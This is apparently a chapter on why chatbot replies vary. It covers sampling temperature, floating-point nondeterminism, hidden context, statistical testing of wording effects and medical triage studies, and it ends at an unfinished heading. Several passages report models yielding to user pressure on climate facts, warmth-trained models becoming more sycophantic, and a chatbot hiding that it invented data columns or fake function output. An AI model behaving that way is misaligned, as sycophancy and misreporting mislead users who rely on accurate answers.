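When users object, a model may abandon a correct answer. UNESCO and University College London studied this in *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, a report released at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. In a separate experiment, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by presenting made-up evidence.

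All 15 models gave way at least some of the time, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Some models agreed that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If accuracy fell by roughly the share of answers that changed, about a quarter of the correct answers changed at the first objection, and about two-thirds stayed the same under all three kinds of pressure.

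It is also unclear which chatbots the finding applies to. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report names only two of the 15 models in this experiment and gives no separate results for any of them. Illingworth therefore ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false climate claims and the same three kinds of pressure in a total of 27 conversations.

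No chatbot changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT, used without an account, stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations. In four of those five, it stopped after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. This is less serious than endorsing a false claim, but a user could easily take the omission as agreement.

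If chatbots had a one-in-four chance of giving way at the first objection, the chance that none would do so in 27 conversations would be about 1 in 2,400, so the difference from the UNESCO result is probably not just luck. However, the test used only three claims and three chatbots, so the conversations weren't independent, and the claims may have been easier to defend than those in the report. The test suggests that some current chatbots are firmer, but it can't show how often they give way.

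### Why models yield

Attention lets a model use the user's objection in its next reply, but the question and the original answer are still in the context, so a model that abandons a correct answer hasn't lost access to it. As with a reworded question, whether the model changes its answer depends on how far ahead the correct answer was and how strongly the objection shifts the scores towards the user's claim.

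The size of that shift depends on the model's parameters, which training sets. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) provides evidence for this. Researchers trained existing models to sound friendlier, and the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories, according to the University of Oxford (2026). They were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The training changed the models' parameters but not the design of self-attention.

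Training may also explain why models keep their wrong guesses in one experiment and abandon correct answers in another. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, simulated users added facts without saying that the model was wrong, so the cooperative response was to build on its earlier reply. In the climate experiment, it was to agree with the objection. A model trained to be helpful and agreeable could make both mistakes, although neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

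Developers can't simply train models never to back down, because users sometimes correct real mistakes. Made-up evidence is also hard to dismiss if the model can't look it up. Changing an answer because the user says "I don't think that's right" is a clearer fault, since the user has given no reason to change it.

The form of the objection also matters. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same claims as questions and as statements. The models showed almost no sycophancy when responding to questions, but 24 percentage points more when responding to statements. A user who doubts an answer may therefore do better to ask "What is the evidence for that?" than to say it is wrong.

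## Sending the same message twice

A user who sends a chatbot the same question in two new chats will often get two different replies. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces such differences to parts of the system other than self-attention, including the random choice of tokens, the server's arithmetic and text that the user never sees. Prompt sensitivity can't explain them, because the visible wording and order haven't changed. Self-attention doesn't explain them either, because a transformer that receives the same tokens and does the same arithmetic computes the same probabilities every time.

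### Picking tokens at random

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. With only two candidates, the earlier formula for the probability of the higher-scoring token becomes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{lead}/T}}$$

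where the lead is the difference between the two scores and $T$ is the temperature.

Suppose a user asks for a pet suited to a small flat, and the next token will be either "cat", with a score of 2, or "fish", with a score of 1:

| Temperature | "cat" | "fish" | Chance that two identical messages get different animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 21% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
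| 2 | 62% | 38% | 47% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. The scores and the attention weights behind them are the same in every row, because the software applies temperature only after the model has finished its calculation for that token.

If the software picks "fish", the reply will probably discuss tanks and filters, while a reply that begins with "cat" will probably discuss litter trays. The difference starts when the software picks the word, and self-attention then carries it into every later token.

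The longer a reply is, the more chances the software has to pick a different token. If it has a 99% chance of picking the most probable token at each step, the chance that it does so for 300 tokens in a row is about 5%. A reasoning model also writes its working one token at a time, so an early difference there can lead to a different conclusion. The randomness normally enters when the software picks a token. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a different conclusion doesn't mean the network itself chooses a line of reasoning at random.

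An unusual token has larger consequences when a model controls other software, because it could change an action rather than just the phrasing of a reply. Hydari and Iqbal use an invented example of a customer-service system handling a refund dispute. At temperature 1, the system has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of passing the case to a person, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the refund. At temperature 2, the chance of a denial rises to 8%.

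Many systems remove unlikely tokens before picking one. One method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a total of 90%, the customer-service system at temperature 1 would keep its three most likely actions and never deny the request.

Developers could avoid random picks by always taking the most probable token, but this can make text repetitive, as it did with the Pythia models. Software normally makes the picks using random-looking numbers that a formula computes from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities at every step, it produces the same reply.

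### Why temperature 0 isn't enough

Identical requests can get different replies even with the temperature set to 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, traces this to rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a more extreme case from He's article, a computer added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

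Real chips keep more digits than this while adding, but they have the same problem. In every layer, a transformer computes each entry of its vectors by adding up hundreds or thousands of products. Adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

The order depends partly on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep all the chip's processing units busy, so each unit can calculate whole sums on its own. In a small batch, some units would be idle, so the software may split one long sum between several units and then add their partial results. The numbers calculated for one user's message can therefore differ slightly depending on how many other people are using the server, even though their messages don't enter that user's context.

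If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same replies. But users can't control what other people send, so the replies look random to them. A popular explanation was that a chip's processing units finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the result of the same calculation. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is mostly wrong for language models. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time.

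Like attention, ordinary matrix multiplication and the rescaling of vectors between layers involve long sums, so a language model without attention would have the same problem.

### A thousand identical requests

To see how much this matters, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0, with reasoning off. The model produced 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Two replies chosen at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time.

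All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where they gave the physicist's place of birth. At the next token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The 992 must have split again later, because there were 80 different versions in all.

Rounding can change the choice of token only when two tokens are almost tied. Rewording a message can also change the choice in such cases, but here the user's text is the same.

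The experiment used only one prompt and one model. Counting distinct replies also exaggerates the practical effect, because a single changed word makes a reply distinct. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a reply stays the same when a request is repeated. They ran requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them while the server handled several at once. Hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference, and some replies of 512 tokens matched completely. After that difference, most replies diverged almost immediately.

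For questions with one right answer, the effect is smaller. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server that always picked the most probable token, and the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). So if a chatbot uses a temperature well above 0, a different answer to the same problem is more likely to come from random picks than from rounding.

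Replies can differ even when a server handles only one request at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines servers that store the keys and values from the beginning of a prompt and reuse them. Reuse changes how many tokens the software processes at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. If the server reuses work stored from the first of two identical messages, the second may get a different reply. The paper also cites a study in which test scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

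### Making replies repeatable

Engineers can fix this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which they call batch invariance. When Horace He used software that did this, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

This made the server slower. On a smaller Qwen3 model, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. An improved attention routine reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than normal.

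The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method within weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang's version, but the overhead depends heavily on the workload. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server running 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable reply, all of them had to use the slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

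Gond and colleagues propose generating the reply quickly, then checking it in short stretches with the additions done in a fixed order. If a token doesn't match, the software goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. Requests that don't have to be repeatable can skip the check.

Later methods reduced the slowdown further. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the standard fast routines but controls the size of the batches they receive. It produced 15–324% more text in the same time than full batch invariance. Xin and colleagues fixed the values that software uses to choose between fast routines. On two models, their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into SGLang and another popular program, vLLM.

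By late 2026 the remedy is available but far from universal. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes it as an optional beta setting that may slow the model down. DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines for training and running its models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they add little time. Most demand comes from developers, who want to find bugs and make reinforcement learning more stable. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that repeatable replies were still used mainly for debugging and verification.

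People who use a chatbot through a website usually have no such setting. Some companies let developers choose a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these companies may promise only a best effort to repeat the output, because they can change their servers. A seed controls the random picks but not the rounding. vLLM's documentation gives an example that controls both, with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, so even text written with random picks can be repeatable.

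A repeatable answer isn't necessarily a better one. If a model gets a sum wrong, batch invariance may only ensure that it makes the same mistake every time.

### Text the user doesn't see

Two identical messages can also reach the model in different contexts. The software may add the developer's hidden instructions (often called a system prompt), the date, saved notes about the user, or the results of a web search. Someone who asks "How many days until Christmas?" on Sunday and again on Monday should get different answers, because the date has changed.

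Self-attention plays a direct part here, since it lets the hidden text affect the reply. But the model is reacting to a real difference in its context, because only the text the user typed was the same both times. Companies can also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and then the parameters differ too.

The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun to track how language models' answers vary from day to day. For its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then examined repeated answers to 22 of those questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

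Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed changes in a policy or figure. Others gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

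Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a consistent model as one that gives materially the same answer over time and when someone asks in different ways. This is a sensible standard for the public, who need reliable answers whatever causes a change, but it combines the effects of wording with those of everything else that can vary between two days. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, you can't tell from the two answers alone whether it picked different tokens, found a better web page or was updated overnight.

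An earlier trial by the charity gives better evidence for the role of search results. From February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about suspect claims just before publishing its own fact checks, then asked again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models initially accepted an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. After Full Fact published its article, all the models that had made this mistake answered correctly.

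In several other cases, the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which strongly suggests that the articles led to the corrections. A web search that finds a fact check gives the model information it didn't have before, even though the user's question is the same. But without several answers to each question from before the articles were published, it is hard to know how many models would have changed their answer anyway.

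New information didn't always help. After Full Fact exposed a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model gave corrected answers, but answers from two other Gemini models still described it as real. Grok's answers also stopped including a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then included the false claim that he wasn't the mayor.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI also said the developer channel didn't reflect the usual ChatGPT experience. Both companies have an interest in playing down the errors, but the same question can get different answers through an app and through the developer channel. Full Fact couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online, so it sampled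 three Gemini models through the developer channel. It accessed ChatGPT and Grok without specifying a model, so those models may have changed during the trial.

### Telling a wording effect from chance

Because identical messages can get different replies, a user can't tell much about which of two wordings is better from one reply to each. Suppose a user tries each wording five times and gets four correct answers with the first and two with the second. Chance could easily produce that difference, even though it looks clear.

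Fisher's exact test calculates how easily. Six of the ten replies were correct. If the wording had no effect, any six of the ten were equally likely to be the correct ones, and there are 210 ways to choose six from ten. In 50 of these, the first wording gets four correct answers and the second gets two. In another 5, the first gets five and the second gets one. Counting the same gaps in favour of the second wording adds 55 more. The probability of a gap at least this large is therefore

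$$p=\frac{50+5+50+5}{210}\approx 0.52$$

Two equally good wordings with six correct answers between them would differ by this much about half the time. Five replies to each are too few to tell whether one wording is better.

The same success rates become much stronger evidence in a larger sample:

| Replies to each wording | Correct with the first | Correct with the second | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
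| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 12 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 16 | 8 | 0.02 |

Researchers often treat a *p* below 0.05 as statistically significant. With 20 replies each, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, so the difference meets that standard.

A real difference won't always show up so clearly. If the true success rates are 80% and 40%, a user needs about 27 replies to each wording for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the rates are 80% and 70%, the user needs roughly 300. Aithos ran each version of its share-trading scenario 300 times, so it could detect much smaller differences than a user who tries a prompt a few times.

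A very large difference takes fewer replies to detect. If the first wording gets five correct answers out of five and the second gets none, *p* is 2/252, or about 0.008. The same method works for a change between Sunday and Monday. If all five of Sunday's replies are wrong and all five of Monday's are right, chance is an unlikely explanation. The change may be due only to random sampling if both days have a mix of right and wrong replies.

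The test can show that two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain, but not why. If someone sends all the messages with one wording on Sunday and all those with the other on Monday, an overnight update could look like a wording effect. It is better to alternate the wordings, start a new chat each time, use the same model throughout, and turn off saved memory, as well as web search unless the question needs it. The user should also decide in advance which answers count as correct and how many messages to send, because stopping as soon as one wording does better makes it more likely that the difference is due to chance.

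Trying many wordings causes a similar problem. Even if all of them are equally good, about one comparison in twenty can have a *p* below 0.05. Someone who tests twenty rewordings and keeps the best one should therefore test it again with new replies.

At temperature 0, repeating a question adds little information about its wording, because most of the replies will give the same answer. Even at higher temperatures, twenty replies to one question only show which wording works better for that question, and Sadrieh found that the best wording often differs from one example to the next.

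To find out whether one wording is better in general, a user can try both on many different questions. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the model answers 15 correctly only with the first wording and 5 correctly only with the second. It gets the other 80 right with both wordings or wrong with both, so they don't help to choose between them. If the wordings were equally good, the 20 remaining questions would be like 20 fair coin tosses, and a split of 15 to 5 or wider in either direction would happen about 4% of the time. So the first wording is probably better for questions of that kind, at least with that model.

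## Describing symptoms to a chatbot

People who feel ill usually describe their symptoms to a chatbot once, in their own words, and rarely try other wordings to compare the answers. They often want to know whether to see a doctor. Doctors use the word triage for deciding how soon a patient needs care, and where. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, of which nearly one in five involved the user's own symptoms or the discussion of a condition.

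### Typing errors, tone and gender

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested whether the style of a patient's message changes a model's advice. They started with 61 invented cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to gender, such as ovarian cancer. They made nine altered versions of each. A simple program added typing errors, spaces or exclamation marks, or put everything in capitals or lower case. A small Llama model rewrote the text to sound uncertain or "colourful", or to swap or remove the patient's gender.

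GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered every version three times. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get something like a test or a referral. Since identical messages can also get different advice, they subtracted the changes that occurred when they simply sent the original again. These are the remaining differences for advice to manage at home, in percentage points:

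| Change to the message | Advice changed | Newly told to manage at home | Newly told to manage at home when clinicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
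| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases that clinicians had labelled, so it can be higher than the one before it. On average, the second column of figures is about half the first, which suggests that the advice moved towards more care about as often as towards less. Overall accuracy on these cases didn't change, but a patient wrongly told to stay at home could still be harmed.

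Women fared worse than men in most comparisons. The advice they received about seeing a clinician changed more often, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit. When the researchers added extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. Advice about managing symptoms at home often changed more for men, but women were more likely to be wrongly told to stay home. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

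The altered messages were also meant to represent people with health anxiety, limited English or little experience of computers. No such patients took part, so the study can't show how much these groups would be affected.

In a separate test, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examination questions. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average after changes to gender, spelling or layout. The drop was 7.5 points when a model received a full case description and 7.6 when it got the facts over several turns. These figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

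### When a cue should change the advice

Extra spaces contain no information about an illness, so a model should not change its advice because of them, even if either answer would be defensible on its own. It is harder to judge whether tone should affect the advice. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used similar rewrites in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They instructed the Llama model to make messages uncertain by adding words such as "possibly", "maybe" and "suppose", and colourful by adding exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really" and "very".

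Such words can change the clinical facts. "My chest is very tight" describes a worse symptom than "My chest is tight", and "I possibly took two tablets" leaves the dose in doubt. The two largest figures for changed advice therefore come from the rewrites most likely to have altered what the patient reported. But an intensifier should, if anything, make a model more cautious, and it is hard to defend as reasonable that colourful language produced the most new advice to stay at home.

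Hesitation can also matter medically. A patient who can't say when a pain began may be confused, and sudden confusion is a warning sign, but the patient may just talk that way. One message often isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the sensible response is a follow-up question.

Other people's opinions raise the same difficulty. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 cases, each under 16 conditions. When the message mentioned family or friends who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is clear evidence of an effect but leaves its size uncertain. A relative who has watched the patient all evening may have useful evidence, but a friend's guess that it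 is probably nothing shouldn't count for much, especially when missing an emergency would be far worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

One way to judge the models is to compare them with people who have medical training. The MedPerturb researchers gave the same cases to 36 medical students and concluded that changes of gender and tone affected the models more. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one:

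$$\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $a$ is the yes-or-no answer to the original, and $b$ is the answer to the altered version. The researchers treat a high value as a sign of stable advice. But the value also depends on how much the answers vary between patients, and the models almost never recommended managing at home.

Suppose a model recommends home care for 2 patients out of 100, and its advice stays the same for all 100 after the change. The formula gives 0.10. Suppose students recommend home care for 40 out of 100 and switch their advice for 20 of the 100, ten in each direction. The formula gives 0.18, so the students look more stable even though their advice changed and the model's didn't. The study's result therefore doesn't establish that models are more sensitive to tone than people are.

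The students also often disagreed with each other. When a language model had summarized a case, the students recommended home care over 30% more often, while the models' average advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or understated important details. Still, the students are an imperfect standard, and experienced doctors might have responded differently.

### What gets lost between a patient and a model

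Researchers wrote or edited the messages in these experiments, but in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote their own. In a randomized study run from August to October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK acted out scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Each of three groups used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

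When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the best course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

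The chats show roughly where the right condition was lost:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final list | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 points disappeared before the model mentioned a relevant condition and at least 34 afterwards.

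Part of the early loss came from details that users left out. In 16 of the 30 chats the researchers read, the first message was incomplete. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. People without medical training may not know that it matters whether a headache came on suddenly or built up over a day. Self-attention can't make up for missing details because it can only use what is in the context.

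In other chats, the model had a detail but seems to have misjudged its importance. Two replies focused on a side issue, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more chats, the model answered correctly at first, then added wrong answers when the user gave more details. Attention could play a part in such errors, as it seems to when an irrelevant clause leads a model to get a mathematics problem wrong, but it's impossible to tell from the transcripts whether it did.

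In the most worrying example, two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. This looks like an effect of wording, but random choice of tokens could also explain it, since each message got only one reply.

The later loss occurred when users chose among the models' suggestions, and had nothing to do with attention inside the model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Many had seen a relevant condition but didn't recognize that it was relevant.

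The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse than they did. The models are also old. But the study gives a good reason to doubt tests that don't involve people. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and had trouble with different scenarios than real people did.

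### Chatbots that ask questions first

Most medical tests of language models use cases that someone has already organized. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such cases and what patients actually bring the "preformulation gap". *CARE-Bench* suggests that the best reply to a vague message may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning. A long answer that mixes self-care, emergency warnings and questions can leave the patient unsure what to do.

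In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in a trial that Google ran through its Fitbit app. They randomly assigned 13,917 people in the US to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots. All five used Gemini 2.0 Flash but had different instructions. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as where the symptom is, when it began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

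Each chatbot listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the one the participant reported getting from a health professional. The chatbots that interviewed the user were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The interviewing chatbots that asked standard medical questions got 77.5% right and those that chose their own questions got 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for more information seems to have mattered more than how the chatbot chose its questions.

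Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date. Google was also testing its own model. Even so, random assignment makes it likely that the interviews caused the improvement. The trial didn't test whether people understood the list or acted sensibly on it, so it supports interviews as a remedy for missing details but not for correct suggestions that users overlook.

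Because the chatbots differed only in their instructions, a user might get some of the same benefit by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask about the symptoms before it suggests a cause, though the trial didn't test this.

### Newer models

Later models still misjudge urgency, even when no patient relays the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the right level of urgency in 77.3% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. In high-risk cases, they recommended care that wasn't urgent enough 8%, 16% and 22% of the time, respectively.

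The answer format researchers require can greatly change a chatbot's advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Their prompts required a choice from A to D and told the chatbot to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave five newer models an asthma emergency with and without the lettered choices. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts with either format.

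This is strong evidence that a required format can hide good advice, but the problem goes beyond format. Accuracy across 17 scenarios rose only from 63.6% to 70.1% when the researchers replaced the exam-style prompts with messages like those a patient would write. When they removed the exam instructions from some of the original study's prompts, some models did better and others worse. They also report that every model correctly handled diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in every trial, which is true of the scenarios they had language models write but not of the original prompts. With those prompts, Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning off, recommended emergency care in only 9 of 16 versions of the case, which differed in details such as the patient's race and gender and whether someone had played the symptoms down.

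Putting reliable evidence in the prompt doesn't remove the inconsistency either. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked positive and negative versions of a question, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" The answers to the two versions agreed about the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive version twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so most of the disagreement was there without any change of wording.

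The gap was wider when the user kept pressing in one direction, with 70.7% agreement compared with 78.4% when both conversations were positive. Replacing technical terms with plain ones made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for patients who don't know the medical term, though a chatbot that searches for its own evidence might find different documents for "womb cancer" and "uterine carcinosarcoma".

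### Whether attention is to blame

None of these studies isolates attention as the cause of a change in advice, though *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) names it as a cause. The study tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 reworded multiple-choice medical questions for each kind of change. Scores fell from about 98–99% to 94–95% when the sentence structure changed. In one example, a model switched from the correct diagnosis, a chronic lung disease, to fluid in the lungs. Alkaeed writes that the reordering disrupted the model's attention mechanism, but didn't measure or change attention. The paper also describes the same scores as accuracy in one place and the share of valid responses in another, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

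A patient's wording affects the reply through attention, as does any other text in the prompt, but an error in the reply may originate elsewhere. A typo can change the tokens before attention begins, and training may have taught a model to associate an excitable tone with a minor complaint.

Researchers could test these explanations in the open models from *The Medium is the Message* by replacing the attention scores for a misspelled or colourful message with those for the original, then checking whether the model gives its original advice. The same swap mostly worsened performance on Zhu and colleagues' misspelled mathematics problems, so attention may not be what goes wrong when a patient misspells a symptom.

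## How users explain what they see

People who use a chatbot see its replies, but not the attention weights, the tokens it nearly produced or the hidden instructions. When a reply surprises them, they have to come up with their own explanation, which affects what they do next. They may rephrase the question if they think the chatbot made a mistake, or stop using it if they think it has a hostile mind.

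### A mistake or a will of its own

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5, exposed them to meaningless replies, and then interviewed them. Participants who had studied computer science or often used language models treated these replies as errors. Novices thought the system was acting on its own. The replies also changed how participants saw ChatGPT, from something polite and soothing to an unfamiliar "alien" or a humanlike being that might be hostile.

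Interviews with 20 people can show what kinds of explanation people give, but not how common each is. The replies were also much stranger than a wrong answer to a reworded question. "Error" is the better explanation, but it is vague because an unlucky choice of token, a misspelling and a stray paragraph can all cause an error, and each needs a different remedy.

What a chatbot writes after an error also affects users. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024, donated by 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT predicted increased use the following week better than any kind of completed task did. Students who had to revise their prompts or ask for clarification were more likely to stop using ChatGPT.

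The researchers think students find it rewarding when a chatbot admits a problem and fixes it. But they didn't assign apologies at random, and students who complain may already be the most enthusiastic users. An apology is poor evidence that the chatbot has found a mistake, since models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user objects.

### Abilities the chatbot didn't have

Some users misunderstand what a system can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied chats from 2023 and 2024 with a free public chatbot. It ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and couldn't open web pages, run code, produce images or remember earlier chats, so a request that relied on any of these abilities suggested a misunderstanding.

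Language models screened 11,429 conversations that included Python code. After removing duplicates and text in other languages, the researchers had 754 flagged conversations that they had checked by hand. Of these, 450 contained at least one such request. The table shows the four most common kinds:

| What the request assumed | Conversations | Chatbot explicitly stated a limit | Users who made the request in more than one conversation |
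|---|---|---|---|
| It could read a web page | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| It could work as a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| It could run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| It could produce images or sound | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

In one chat, a user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The model guessed the column names, and the program failed. The model's next reply was that the user should make sure the dataset contained those columns, with no mention that it had made them up. Another user asked for random numbers to decide moves in a game, and the model presented its numbers as the output of "the random function". It described them as "purely hypothetical examples" only after repeated questions.

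O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people stopped asking for pictures because they could see that none appeared, whereas an invented summary of a web page looks much like a real one. They acknowledge that users whose requests visibly failed may simply have left. The figures can't show how common these misunderstandings are, because the screening missed some and a few users may have been testing the chatbot. Many current chatbots can open web pages and run code, so whether the same assumption is right may depend on the product.

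A few of the misunderstandings were about context. In eight conversations, the user referred to an earlier chat as if the model had access to it. In five others, the user typed something like "clear", apparently to erase the conversation, and was never told that no such command existed. The old messages stayed in the context and could still affect the next answer.

The researchers also looked for users who were surprised to get different replies to the same prompt, but found no clear cases because few people repeated a prompt. Many users may therefore never notice that replies vary between runs, because they see only one.

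### Guessing the next answer from the last one

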